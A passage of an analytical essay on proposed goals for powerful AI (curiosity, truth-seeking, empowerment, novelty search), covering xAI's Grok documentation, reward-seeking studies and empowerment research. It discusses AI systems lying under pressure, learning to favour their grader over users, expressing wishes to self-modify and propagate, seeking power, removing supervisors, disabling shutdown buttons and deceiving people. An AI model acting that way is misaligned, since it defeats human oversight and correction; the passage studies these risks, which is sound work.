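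Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more general objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book about superintelligence. They argue that an AI whose overriding concern was truth would be deadly to us, because it could find and produce truths more efficiently than by keeping people happy, healthy and free. They give no calculation, and the human brain uses little power for what it does, but their claim requires only that some other use of the same resources would produce more truths. Unlike a machine built for research, free people spend much of their time on things that teach nobody anything new.

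Musk can answer that he values people as something to study rather than as researchers. But this doesn't settle which kind of human existence is the most instructive. The table separates three conclusions that he treats as one.

| What the AI does | Keeps information about humans | Keeps humans alive | Humans live well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans everyone, then takes the Earth apart | Yes | No | No |
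| Keeps people in tanks for experiments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lets half flourish and makes half suffer | Yes | Yes | Half of them |
| Watches human society without interfering | Yes | Yes, unless a disaster kills them | Only as well as they manage by themselves |
| Helps human civilization to prosper | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The argument supports the first conclusion well. Humanity is the only civilization we know of, a curious mind could not recover the information if it destroyed every trace, and storing a record takes few resources. The AI might still discard details it considered unimportant, including ones that people would care about.

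The argument gives weaker support for keeping people alive, and that support is probably temporary. An AI that could not yet simulate people accurately would have a reason to keep some alive, because a living person can answer questions that nobody thought to ask while making the scan. That reason would weaken as its simulations improved. The number of people it kept would depend on how many it needed for its studies.

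Musk's argument barely supports the third conclusion. He told Patel that eliminating humanity would be less interesting than seeing it "grow and prosper", but the other rows of the table are also alternatives to elimination. People's welfare doesn't count towards the AI's score, so they would live well only if that happened to teach the AI the most. An AI that wanted to observe how people behave without interference would even have a reason not to cure diseases or stop wars.

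Musk named Iain Banks's Culture novels when he described the future he hopes for. In those books, powerful machines and humans share a rich civilization, and the machines care about humans as well as about knowledge. Alexander also calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, but says it can't be the whole plan for keeping the AI safe.

### Rewarding curious behaviour may not produce curiosity

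Everything so far assumes that engineers can give an AI the goal they choose. Alexander doubts this. Many different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training, and reinforcement learning rewards only the behaviour.

He imagines an AI that gets a reward whenever it seems curious. It uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity, but its trainers still don't know what it has learned to want. It might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and destroy the solar system because it would then know everything about the empty space left behind. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate the picture. Or it might seek complexity under a definition that counts random noise as more complex than people, and eventually replace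 people with noise. None of these goals would necessarily show during training, when the AI is too weak to act on them.

The AI might also not value knowledge for its own sake. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an agent with a different goal would still investigate things, because it could estimate how useful new information would be. People investigate an odd patch of soil because they feel curious, whereas a machine could notice that such patches occasionally hide something valuable and check them whenever doing so takes little effort.

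Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe once, then turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. For the first million years, it would seem to love novelty. They argue that such an agent would see no reason to acquire a love of discovery, since that would distract it from cheesecake. They allow that language models, like humans, might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, but the trainers would still have to find out which ones.

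The AI could also learn to want whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. If curiosity training works in the same way, the AI could learn to produce whatever its grader scores as curiosity.

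Varied training may not prevent this. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues, explains mathematically why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Anyone who wanted an AI to be curious about everything would naturally train it on many subjects, which might favour reward-seeking.

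Musk has two answers to the problem. He told Patel that reality is the best verifier, because a badly designed rocket blows up however well its designer argues. Testing against reality rewards accurate beliefs about physics, but as Patel pointed out, an AI can understand physics perfectly and still lie to people about what it has built. Patel also mentioned scientists who did good physics under the Nazi and Soviet governments. Musk replied that scientists trapped in such a system will do physics within it. That may excuse some of them, but Musk is conceding that people can seek the truth about rockets while building them for a murderous government.

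His second answer is a "debugger" for AI minds, which would trace a mistake or an attempt at deception back to its origin in training. A tool that could reliably show an AI's goals would solve much of the installation problem. But it would help just as much with installing any other goal, so it gives no reason to choose curiosity.

Musk also argues that explicit moral training can backfire, because an AI that learns to be Luigi, the hero of a video game, also learns what it would take to be his evil opposite, Waluigi. In 2023, Alexander thought there was little evidence for this effect. He added that a curious AI could flip into its opposite too, and might sterilize the Earth because it preferred boring moon dust to interesting cities.

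Alexander would rather train AI to follow orders first. Someone could then order it to be as curious as possible, and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. An AI with curiosity as its final goal would have no reason to stop. Musk might answer that a vastly superior AI won't take orders for long. If so, Alexander's approach is safer only while the AI still obeys, but that is also when people can discover and correct a mistake.

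### What xAI trains Grok to do

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, says the company's mission is to understand the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI", so the current Grok models are not an attempt to build a maximally curious agent. To reduce the risk of losing control, the framework relies on human oversight that can keep up with more capable models, training against deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and tests in controlled environments, rather than on the AI finding humans interesting.

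xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, calls Grok a "helpful, truth-seeking AI assistant" and never mentions curiosity. After its initial training on large amounts of data, the model learns from examples and from reinforcement learning with "human and synthetic reward signals". Another language model judges how serious any undesirable behaviour is, and the training process lowers the reward accordingly. Truth-seeking therefore does affect the training, mainly through penalties for dishonesty, but nothing in the card describes a reward for learning about the universe. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceX promoted a later model, Grok 4.5, mainly as a tool for coding and office tasks, while Musk again called it "maximally truth-seeking". Both xAI's card for Grok 4.5 and its card for Grok 4.6 mention additional training on anonymized records of work done in Cursor.

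Truth-seeking cannot replace curiosity in Musk's argument. A perfectly honest AI might answer every question correctly but have no wish to learn more, so it would have no reason to keep people around to study. A very curious AI might deceive people whenever that made for a better experiment.

The evidence on honesty is mixed too. On a modified version of MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, xAI found that the rate of lying fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20. The company suggests the newer model may simply be better at following instructions. On one of its sycophancy tests, the rate hardly changed, from 36% to 35%. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version of the framework, argues that MASK measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it towards a conclusion, and provides little evidence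 about whether it pursues goals of its own. That earlier framework set a 50% limit on the rate of lying. According to an addition to the same post on LessWrong, xAI announced a coding model a week later that had scored 71.9%. The company said this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant.

A model's behaviour can also depart far from the purpose of a short instruction. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how xAI told Grok in 2025 not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations, and Musk said it had been too eager to please and be manipulated. The incident is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

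When xAI asked Grok 4.20 what it would do without any duties or constraints, the model expressed desires to modify itself, increase its own intelligence, propagate itself and explore the universe, according to its card. These desires resemble the spread of intelligence in Musk's third step, but the card reports no accompanying wish to preserve humanity. The answer is weak evidence about Grok's real goals, since a language model may be repeating what AIs say in fiction.

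xAI has published less about Grok's intended character than some of its competitors have about their models. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, counts Anthropic's and OpenAI's long statements of how their models should behave as AI constitutions, but does not count xAI's system prompts, the instructions Grok receives before a conversation. Mowshowitz wrote in February 2026 that xAI's former safety team had left, citing news reports based partly on anonymous sources. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job.

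By August 2026 Musk was also describing another way to give Grok good values. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reports that he told SpaceX employees that Grok would learn from the company's internal data and inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs, and that they should think of themselves as its parents. This might do more than curiosity to make Grok care about people. But it would also give Grok the morality of one company's staff, and Musk had originally favoured curiosity because it seemed to avoid choosing whose morality to use.

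## Empowerment: keeping options open as a goal

A designer who doesn't want to choose a morality for an AI could tell it to keep options open and let others decide what to do with them. People follow a similar rule when they save money without knowing what they will spend it on, or when they prefer Othello positions with many legal moves. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) started from examples like these and expressed the rule as a formula for measuring options. The danger of having an AI maximize this measure depends largely on whose options it counts.

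### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin and colleagues treat the link between an agent's actions and its later observations as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by acting and receives it by observing the result. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the greatest amount of information that the agent could send over the next *n* steps:

*E* = max Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s*|*a*) log₂ [*p*(*s*|*a*) / *p*(*s*)]

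Here *a* is a sequence of *n* actions and *s* is what the agent observes at the end. The environment determines *p*(*s*|*a*), the probability of each observation after each sequence. The maximum is over all possible probability distributions *p*(*a*) on the sequences. Empowerment therefore measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation has zero bits of empowerment. If the environment is deterministic, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different final observations the agent can produce.

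At each step, an agent on a five-by-five grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. In two steps it can reach 13 cells from the centre, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits, but only 6 from a corner, which gives 2.58 bits. An agent that maximizes two-step empowerment will walk to the centre. It will also try to stay alive, because if a predator eats it, all its actions will have the same effect and its empowerment will be zero.

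Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on an open grid and calculated the agent's empowerment over five steps. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. If the agent can't move the box, its empowerment is lower near the box because some paths are blocked. If it can push the box, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because different routes to the same cell leave the box in different places.

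The pushable box example suggests how an optimizer could get a high score easily. On the small grid the agent has only 25 two-step sequences, so its empowerment can't exceed log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits. It can reach that limit without leaving the corner if a device records every move it attempts, including moves into the wall. People could get a high score in the same way. Someone who types 1,000 letters can produce any of 26¹⁰⁰⁰ texts, which is about 4,700 bits, while a choice among a billion different lives is only 30 bits. Almost all of a person's measured empowerment could therefore come from typing, even if the person were locked in a prison cell.

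Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, points out related shortcuts. An agent in a world of text could get nearly the maximum empowerment from a command that echoes whatever it types, and an agent with a body could use a mirror. He recommends measuring the agent's effect on the state of the world instead of on its own observations. That removes the reward for merely watching oneself, but it doesn't rule out the typewriter shortcut, because the typed pages are part of the world.

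### Causal entropy counts futures that nobody controls

Tegmark's list of physical goals included causal entropy, which people often confuse with empowerment. Wissner-Gross and Freer introduced it in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013) as the entropy of all the paths that a system could take over some period, with each path as one outcome. They imagined a force that always pushes the system towards states with higher causal entropy. In their simulations, this force moved a particle to the middle of a box and balanced a pole on a cart. They suggested that it might help explain intelligent behaviour.

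The table compares the two quantities over two steps on the five-by-five grid. Path entropy is in bits, with all five moves equally likely.

| Situation | Empowerment | Path entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at the centre | 3.70 | 4.64 |
| Agent in a corner | 2.58 | 2.96 |
| Agent in a corner, with a recorder | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Object at the centre, blown about by a random wind | 0 | 4.64 |

Empowerment and causal entropy are both higher at the centre of an enclosed space than in a corner, but they differ for an object blown about by the wind. The object has as many possible futures as an agent that moves itself, so its causal entropy is just as high, but its empowerment is zero because it controls none of those futures. An AI maximizing causal entropy might therefore keep many futures open without anyone being able to choose among them.

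The physicist Hilbert Kappen replied in a 2013 comment that if time moves in steps and the random pushes are equally strong everywhere, path entropy is the same in every state, so the force is zero. On the grid without walls, for example, 25 equally likely paths start from every cell, so no force acts on the agent. In the *New Yorker*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected that inanimate objects don't behave as the theory describes. These criticisms weaken the claim that physics explains intelligence, but an engineer could still program an AI to maximize path entropy.

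### An AI that maximizes its own power

An AI with its own empowerment as its terminal goal would seek power by definition. People would matter to it only through their effect on its channel capacity. Suppose it can choose between two outcomes, which gives it one bit of capacity, and a human supervisor reverses its choice one time in ten. If the AI can't predict the reversals, its capacity falls to 0.53 bits. Even light supervision would therefore reduce its empowerment by almost half, giving it a strong reason to learn to predict the supervisor or to get rid of them.

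Power can also be an instrumental goal for an AI with a different final goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves a theorem about this. In a simple case, an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to one final state and the right path leads to a choice of three. If the left state has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of any state on the right makes the right path better. Each assignment of rewards that favours the left therefore has three counterparts that favour the right. If the four rewards come from the same random process, an optimal agent turns right 75% of the time. The theorem extends this argument to any fork where the futures on one side include a copy of the futures on the other. Being switched off usually resembles the left path, since it leaves an agent with few futures.

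The result counts all possible reward functions, but engineers don't pick them at random, and an agent trained to want the left state will turn left. It also assumes that the agent behaves optimally, although Turner and Tadepalli later extended it to many agents that don't. The two sets of futures must also match in the right way. The result is a reason to expect power-seeking from an agent whose goals we don't know, but Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), who build on the theorem in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, note that it guarantees nothing about any single agent.

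### Cannell's case for human empowerment

Cannell finds hope in the same idea, because if power helps with almost any goal, an AI can help people without knowing their goals by giving them more power. He thinks evolution took a similar shortcut. By his estimate, people reproduce about 100 billion neural cycles after birth, which is too far ahead for a brain to plan, so evolution gave them drives towards things that are useful for almost everything, such as status, wealth and knowledge. He argues that a very capable AI would need models of itself and other people anyway, and a way to estimate its own power, so to make it altruistic, its designers would only have to put other people's power into its goal instead of its own.

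He stated the claim more formally in a reply to a commenter. Let *V* be what a person values and *P* their power, and let β be the weight they give each year relative to the year before. As β approaches 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present, the best plan for *P* becomes the same as the best plan for *V*.

This goal specifies who should benefit, so it is no longer fully impersonal, but it still measures what people can do rather than how well their lives go.

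The formal claim also leaves out that people have to use power to benefit from it. Suppose a woman's savings double every year and she cares only about how much she spends over the next ten years. Her best plan is to save for nine years and spend everything in the tenth. An AI that maximizes her future options would give her the same advice for the first nine years, but in the tenth it would tell her to keep saving because the money will buy twice as much the next year. The two plans agree 90% of the time, but if she follows the AI's advice, she spends nothing during the ten years she cares about.

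Cannell admits that an altruistic AI and a selfish one would look alike at first, because both would begin by gathering power for themselves. To tell them apart, he would rely on tests in sealed simulations and tools for inspecting the AI's workings.

### Wants that cost power

Cannell concedes that enjoyment can conflict with power. An AI maximizing someone's long-term power would rather they kept $100 than spent it on a good dinner. He proposes that the AI learn what people want in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term, which is why his title contains the word "almost". This is a sensible compromise, but the AI still depends heavily on the learned values that empowerment was supposed to replace.

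Someone also has to choose the time horizon over which empowerment is measured. A commenter argued that an AI with a short horizon will be short-sighted, while one with a long horizon will never let people use anything up. The commenter cited a 2020 experiment by Du and colleagues, in which an AI co-pilot helped a pilot land a simulated lunar module. When the researchers gave the pilot's empowerment too much weight, the co-pilot kept the craft hovering, because landing reduces the pilot's options. Cannell replied that the game was too short, and that a pilot with limited fuel who expected to live on the Moon for years would have more options after landing. He is probably right about that pilot, but his answer confirms that the action that maximizes empowerment depends on the horizon.

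Some choices reduce a person's options however far ahead the AI looks, so an AI that aims to keep people's options open could wrongly stop them from making those choices. One commenter mentioned environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday.

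The hardest case came from a commenter, JenniferRM, who imagined deciding to die after 500 years of mountaineering, mathematics and skiing on the moons of Saturn. Cannell agreed that her death would conflict with an AI's goal of maximizing her power, and argued that any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide. He imagined a contented man named Bob who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour. The earlier Bob would want the AI to step in, and the later Bob would probably accept a cure. The argument is convincing for Bob, whose wish comes from a treatable illness, but it doesn't settle the case of someone who has reached the decision calmly over centuries. Another commenter pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. JenniferRM added that an AI that resists the total loss of her power would also resist any smaller reduction.

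### People changed to want power

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, compared changing values to water running downhill. Some streams end in a nearby pond, while others join a river and reach the ocean, where nobody can tell where the water came from. He feared that an AI maximizing people's power would push everyone's values toward the same endpoint, whether they started out kind, sadistic or devoted to paperclips. The AI would prefer people to want power as an end in itself, because any other desire might lead them to use up some of it.

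Cannell gave two main replies. The first is that a superhuman AI could gather power for people much more effectively than they could themselves, so it would gain little by changing them. The second is that it would have to preserve their identity, or there would be nobody left to empower. The first reply holds only while people contribute little to their own power, and Cannell expects that once human minds run on computers, an AI may want to expand and alter them. Steiner answered the second by arguing that the AI would treat identity as a constraint and change everything about a person that its test of identity allowed.

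A commenter's thought experiment supports Steiner. One AI spends Monday earning money for someone, while another spends Monday brainwashing the person to want more power. If the person is equally powerful in both cases from Tuesday onwards, the formula for empowerment gives both AIs the same score.

Another commenter proposed seating a human in front of a box that encrypts whatever they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's actions would determine everything, yet they could not bring about anything they wanted. Cannell's essay offers a partial remedy: a realistic measure should count only results that a person could plausibly achieve, which would rule out the box but not the typewriter. His example is that some fairly short string of characters would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but nobody can work out what it is.

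### Whose power, or nobody's

Cannell asks whether the AI should empower all of humanity, animals, aliens or even the dead, and answers "maybe yes", depending on how broadly it recognizes agents. He expects that an AI serving a few specific people might try to end reproduction, because it uses resources that could make those people more powerful. An AI serving humanity as a whole might accept some individual losses that hardly reduced total empowerment. One commenter tried to imagine spending a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle and had no idea how to begin, which suggests that our everyday concept of empowerment gives little guidance outside familiar cases.

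A 2023 reply on LessWrong, presented as an open-ended alternative to Cannell's essay, proposes that the AI promote diversity of states instead of human empowerment, which avoids choosing a beneficiary. This would make the goal impersonal again, but as with effective complexity, someone would first have to decide which differences count. If every physical difference counts, a box of 300-bit memory chips offers more diversity than any society, since each chip can be in about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

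### Assistants that don't know what people want

Several research groups have built assistants that try to increase another agent's options. Their experiments test whether empowerment is a useful way to help someone with a limited task, which is a much easier test to pass than whether it would work as the final goal of a powerful AI.

Franzmeyer and colleagues paired an assistant with a "leader", a program that had already learned to pursue rewards the assistant never saw. They tried three measures of how much choice the leader had: the number of states it could reach within a few steps, the entropy of the state it would end up in, and the entropy of its next action. In one grid world, the leader could reach an apple only through a door that stayed open while the assistant stood on a switch. Across three kinds of environment, the assistants did about as well as agents trained directly to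 cooperate, and sometimes better. As Cannell reports, the horizon mattered here too. An assistant that looked far enough ahead let the leader walk down a narrow tunnel to a reward, but a short-sighted one blocked the way because the tunnel offered few options.

The entropy measures are easy to compute, but when chance affects outcomes, the entropy of the leader's future state includes randomness that the leader doesn't control. An assistant could therefore raise its score by making the leader's surroundings less predictable.

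Myers and colleagues measured how much a person's actual behaviour affects the future, which they call effective empowerment. Their program learns to predict future states both with and without the person's current action as an input. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If including the person's left turn makes the predicted probability of a later state four times as high, the reward is 2 bits.

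They also proved that high effective empowerment guarantees a person some reward on average if the assistant looks far enough ahead, every state is reachable, and the average covers goals spread evenly over all possible states. Real people care about a tiny and unusual part of those states, so we can conclude little about any particular person from the theorem.

In the first test, the assistant moved blocks out of a simulated person's way. The method of Du and colleagues did as well as the new method with two blocks, but with more blocks it did worse than random moves, while the new method still worked. The second test used the cooking game *Overcooked*, with a simulated cook that had learned by imitation. The table shows the average scores in three kitchens.

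| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment outperformed the other methods in all three kitchens, but those methods were weak. In two of the kitchens, random moves did at least as well as the method that tried to infer the cook's reward. The tests involved no real people. Myers and colleagues also warn that anyone could reverse the sign of the reward to build an agent that disempowers its target, such as a political opponent.

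Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tested the idea on real programmers. They reasoned that someone typing predictable code has little effect on the future, because anyone would have typed the same thing. So they trained a language model to complete code only as far as it was predictable to another model, and then to hand control back to the programmer. The training data were attempted solutions, all written by a language model, to 4,138 programming problems.

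Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. The comparison assistant was the same model without the special training, and it was limited to short suggestions.

| Measure | Empowerment training | No special training |
|---|---|---|
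| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions that participants accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% is 14 of 18 people, which would happen by chance about 1.5% of the time. Participants also rated the trained assistant's suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In a larger simulation with a language model as the programmer, the method raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a model trained on suggestions of ordinary length.

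The study is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops at the right point. It is weaker evidence for empowerment, because the preferred assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, and the participants didn't compare it with one trained simply to be brief. The summary for general readers in the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* similarly suggests that people enjoy leaving the easy tasks to the assistant and keeping the interesting work. The assistant had also learned only to imitate passages that the researchers selected with an approximate formula, and it never pursued anyone's empowerment as a goal while it was running.

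### What happens to bystanders

All these assistants served one person or agent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025; first titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*) added a bystander. On a five-by-five grid, a user and a bystander each walked to their own goals while an assistant helped the user by moving boxes. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that moved at random did.

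| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The empowerment assistant harmed the bystander in at least a quarter of the layouts, without any instruction to do so. In one layout, it stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it never helped the user.

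Empowerment did less damage than goal inference in all four conditions, though the difference was clear only in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to keep it out of the user's way, while the empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. This protection was therefore accidental, and it might disappear if the assistant had a better model of the bystander.

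An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's goal. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, an assistant with this expanded goal increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and point out that the method does not determine the right weights.

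### Dividing power among many people

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to answer that question with a new measure. They count the goals that people could achieve, allowing for human mistakes and limited knowledge. For every goal *g* that a person might have, the AI estimates *C*(*g*), the chance that they would achieve it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power in bits is

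*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)²

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose which of two coins to toss has four possible results, heads or tails on either coin. They can get any one of these with probability ½ by choosing the right coin, so they have log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

The new measure handles the encryption box well. If the box has a thousand possible results and the person can't predict its workings, they have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting any particular result they want. Their channel capacity would be about 10 bits, but their score on the new measure is about −10. The typewriter remains a problem unless someone leaves trivial differences between texts off the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned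 about human goals in general. That would bring human values back in, though in a weaker form than learning what each person wants.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive much of the measure from axioms and combine the power of different people in this way:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

The sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the AI should avoid inequality. With ξ = 1, two people get these scores:

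| Power of A | Power of B | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.68 |
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0 bits | 100 bits | Just below 0 |

The total power is the same in the first two rows, but the equal split scores higher. The last two rows show that taking away a person's last choice between two options, here A's, lowers the score no matter how much power B gains in return.

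Heitzig and Potham prove that this protection holds against at most 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with one bit each, so with ξ = 1 it holds against only one. If A and two others have one bit each, the score is −0.58. If the AI takes A's last choice and raises the other two to 10 bits each, the score rises to almost 0. To protect A against gains by all the other eight billion people, ξ would have to be about 33. At that setting, the least powerful person would determine almost the whole score, and the AI would have little reason to help anyone else.

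The formula also assumes a fixed population. If designers added each newborn to the sum, every birth would lower the score, so an AI maximizing it would prefer a smaller population. For example, two people with 2 bits each score 1, while three score 0.42. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about population, and about who counts as human, would arise at large scales.

A test of the 2025 version used a small grid world where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

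Their other predictions come from mathematical analysis of simple situations and from informal reasoning. The robot would offer people a manageable number of options, because too many would lead to mistakes. It would sometimes ask for confirmation. In one calculation, where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, asking once is best and cuts the share of commands carried out by mistake to about 1%. Two less welcome predictions are that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them to coordinate, and that it might gain more power for itself than for anyone else.

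The robot would also usually disable a button that could destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would leave a pause button working unless it expected people to press the button too often or thought they depended on the robot too much. Both decisions rest on the robot's estimate of how much good it does, so a robot that overestimated its usefulness would be most likely to disable the buttons when people had good reason to press them.

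## Novelty and open-endedness: definitions and working systems

A search for novelty rewards only behavior it has not produced before, so it has to try new options, whereas an agent can keep its options open without ever using them. Researchers have built such searches since 2008, mostly for problems that more direct methods fail to solve. They have also tried to define open-endedness, a system's capacity to keep producing things that an observer finds new and can still learn from.

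### How novelty search works

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one by how close it comes to a target, and makes altered copies of the best. In novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011) describe in *Abandoning Objectives*, the score measures how differently a candidate behaves from earlier ones. For a robot in a maze, the method works like this:

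1. The researcher decides how to describe behaviour. In the maze, the description is simply the place where the robot stops when its time runs out.
2. The program runs each candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It compares that behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive, a permanent list of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty score is the average distance to the *k* nearest neighbours: ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ).
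4. If the score is above a threshold, the program adds the behaviour to the archive.
5. The program makes altered copies of the highest-scoring candidates and starts again.

Suppose *k* is 3. A robot stops in a crowded corner, where its nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away, so it scores the average, 2. Another stops in an empty corridor, 20, 25 and 30 units from its nearest neighbours, and scores 25. The second robot is more likely to reproduce, even if it is further from the exit. Once several robots have stopped in the corridor, stopping there scores low, and the archive keeps the score low after those robots are gone. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only to know when to end the search.

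### The maze experiment

Lehman and Stanley tested the method in two simulated mazes, using small neural networks to control the robots. They also ran the same algorithm with a reward for stopping close to the goal, and with random selection. They ran each method 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run.

| What the algorithm selected for | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
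| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average, while the search that rewarded closeness to the goal needed 56,000. The hard maze has dead ends near the goal, and a robot has to move well away from the goal to get around them. Rewarding closeness therefore kept the search in the dead ends. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, which releases your fingers only if you push them further in.

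Novelty search succeeds here because the maze limits what a robot can do. There are infinitely many possible neural networks, but a limited number of distinct places where a robot can stop. Once robots have stopped in all the places that are easy to reach, the only way to do something new is to steer through the maze. The networks also start small and grow, so the search tends to try simple behaviours before complicated ones.

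The search worked with quite different descriptions of behaviour. It succeeded when Lehman and Stanley recorded 200 positions along each robot's path, and when they recorded only which of 16 squares the robot stopped in, although the coarse grid made the search about three times slower. It worked much less well when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal. Robots in opposite parts of the maze could then look identical, and the search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

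### When trivial differences never run out

Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the outer walls, so that robots could wander onto an endless plain. Novelty search found the goal in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 2. A robot could now do something new just by leaving the maze at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about the maze. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) similarly reports that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains", and calls describing behaviour the most challenging part of the method. Large spaces can also make the search go round in circles. *BR-NS* (2021) explains that when a behaviour description has many dimensions and the archive is too small, the search can rediscover behaviours that are no longer in the archive.

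A powerful AI with novelty as its terminal goal would have the same problem as a search in the maze without outer walls, because it would have almost unlimited room to produce new but trivial results. Suppose it earns credit for showing new pictures on a screen of 1,000 black or white dots, and a picture's novelty is the number of dots that differ from the most similar earlier picture. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible pictures. If the screen had shown a billion random pictures every second since the Big Bang, the next one would still differ from the most similar earlier one in about a third of its dots. The AI could therefore keep scoring well by showing random static for longer than any civilization could last.

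Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search leads to increasing complexity because the simple behaviours run out. But they note that the most complex behaviours are often irregular and chaotic. Such behaviours do little harm in an experiment that ends when a robot reaches the exit of a maze, but an AI with novelty as its final goal would have no such stopping point.

### A definition that needs an observer

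Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), a team at Google DeepMind, exclude static by asking whether anyone can learn from what a system produces. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, they consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as scientific papers, aircraft designs or strategies for a game. An observer studies the artifacts and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact *T* after seeing the first *t*. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

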